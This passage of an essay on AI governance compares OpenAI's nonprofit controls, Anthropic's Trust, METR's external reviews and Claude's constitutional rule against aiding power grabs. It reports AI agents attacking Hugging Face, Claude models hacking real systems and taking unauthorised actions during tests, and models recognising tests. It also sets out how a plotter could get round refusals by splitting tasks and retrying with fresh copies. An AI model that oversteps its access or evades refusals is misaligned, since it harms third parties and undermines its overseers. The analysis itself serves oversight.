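- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in control of the company or in its mission.

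This agreement is the strongest device in the table above because OpenAI cannot amend it alone. Ending it takes the written consent of both sides, and a court settles disputes. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Class N share would preserve the nonprofit's control even if it sold its 26% stake.

But the agreement has gaps. California gets notice of a change but cannot veto it, so it would have to persuade a judge to block the change within three weeks or try to undo it afterwards. The nonprofit's board may also choose to give up its Class N shares. And the agreement requires the company to publish the OpenAI charter but identifies the text only by its address on OpenAI's website, so OpenAI could argue that a revised charter at the same address satisfies the requirement.

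The biggest weakness is that the nonprofit's board has mostly the same members as the company board it oversees. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The agreement required at least two who did not. OpenAI met that minimum in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Directors who sit on both boards would have to overrule decisions they had probably just helped to make.

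Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, but his return as chief executive within days supports Weissman's pessimism. Another frequent complaint, that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return (Fortune, 2026), is less serious. The agreement protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax return cannot change.

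In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California later sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part over two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The models had not been released, so a power to halt releases could not have stopped them. The committee may review how OpenAI develops models, but it can act only on what it finds out. California sued under unfair competition and public nuisance law, which applies to every business and which OpenAI did not negotiate.

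### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

As Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in the company choose their own successors and gradually gain the right to elect a majority of its directors. The trustees can then change who runs the company, but they have no direct power to stop a particular model. According to Anthropic's version history, since April 2026 they may also request outside reviews of its risk reports, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers requires their approval.

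The Trust has the independence that OpenAI's nonprofit mostly lacks, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, but it also lets shareholders remove a restraint that might reduce their profits. They are most likely to agree to do so when the Trust matters most, because that is when the trustees' decisions would cost them all a great deal.

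### Outside assessors

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its systems much like its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it for money. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can redact confidential information. METR may then disclose any redactions and whether the redacted material affected its conclusions. METR has also investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack and tested OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents.

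METR had already shown that it would criticise a company that gave it access. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's first risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

The next dispute concerned a threshold in Anthropic's policy, which treats it as a warning sign if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Version 3.1 specified that this means progress in what models can do, not researchers' productivity. The clarification probably makes the threshold harder to reach, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

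In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the confidential version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. If that figure has a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true value exceeds 2 is about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which lowers the chance somewhat, but the public wording still suggested far more confidence than the evidence supported.

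METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Only an outsider who had read both versions could have reported the difference between them.

The same episode showed the limits of the arrangement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and it will apply to more and more of the evidence as research speeds up. In March, METR (2026) had read an earlier report in full and assessed Anthropic's redactions to it against four criteria. The Long-Term Benefit Trust or a government agency could do the same for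 METR's own reports and certify that each redaction was necessary.

Readers currently have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of their basis, though this is still better than trusting Anthropic's. But assessors can only publish their findings, not stop a release, and their access depends on agreements with the companies they assess.

### Rules for the models themselves

A company can also train a model to refuse certain orders, including the company's own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. It warns that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation power grabs have always needed. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with a power grab, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

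Claude's constitution offers three tests of legitimacy: whether someone gains power by a fair process or through fraud, coercion or evasion of constitutional limits; whether elections, courts and a free press can still hold that person to account; and whether the person acts openly. Claude should also consider the purpose of checks and balances, since existing law may fail to prevent a harmful concentration of power. These tests suit step-by-step subversion better than a test of legality alone, because such subversion can be mostly lawful, as Fidesz's court reforms were. In the most extreme cases, Claude must refuse without exception. If Claude is persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect manipulation. This rule is the closest AI equivalent to Ulysses' order to ignore his later pleas.

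Claude's refusals would hinder a plotter less than soldiers' refusals would. Suppose a plotter splits a plan into eight ordinary-looking tasks, and Claude refuses each with a probability of 10%. The chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, which would worry a plotter who relied on people. But a user can give a refused task to a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of the first attempt. With three independent attempts at each task, the chance of completing all eight is about 99%. Anthropic can also retrain Claude and rewrite its constitution, while a general cannot quickly change what soldiers are willing to do.

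Evidence about whether models follow such rules is indirect, because there is no publicly known attempt to seize a country with Claude. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth in which a model took unauthorised actions on the internet while a British government institute was testing it. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and in the first three incidents a fault in the test environment had given them internet access. But Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is a particular danger for a rule about legitimacy, because it could lead a model to conclude that a power grab is lawful.

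Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden goals that affect their behaviour everywhere. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test about coups will presumably refuse to help, but this reveals little about what it would do if a minister asked it to help change the retirement age for judges.

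Outside assessors could run a more informative test by giving a model months of routine work for a fictional government and recording when it first objects. Each task would be defensible, but together the tasks would remove the opposition's chance of winning an election. The assessors could then repeat the test with the tasks divided among separate copies, and publish both results before the company releases the model.
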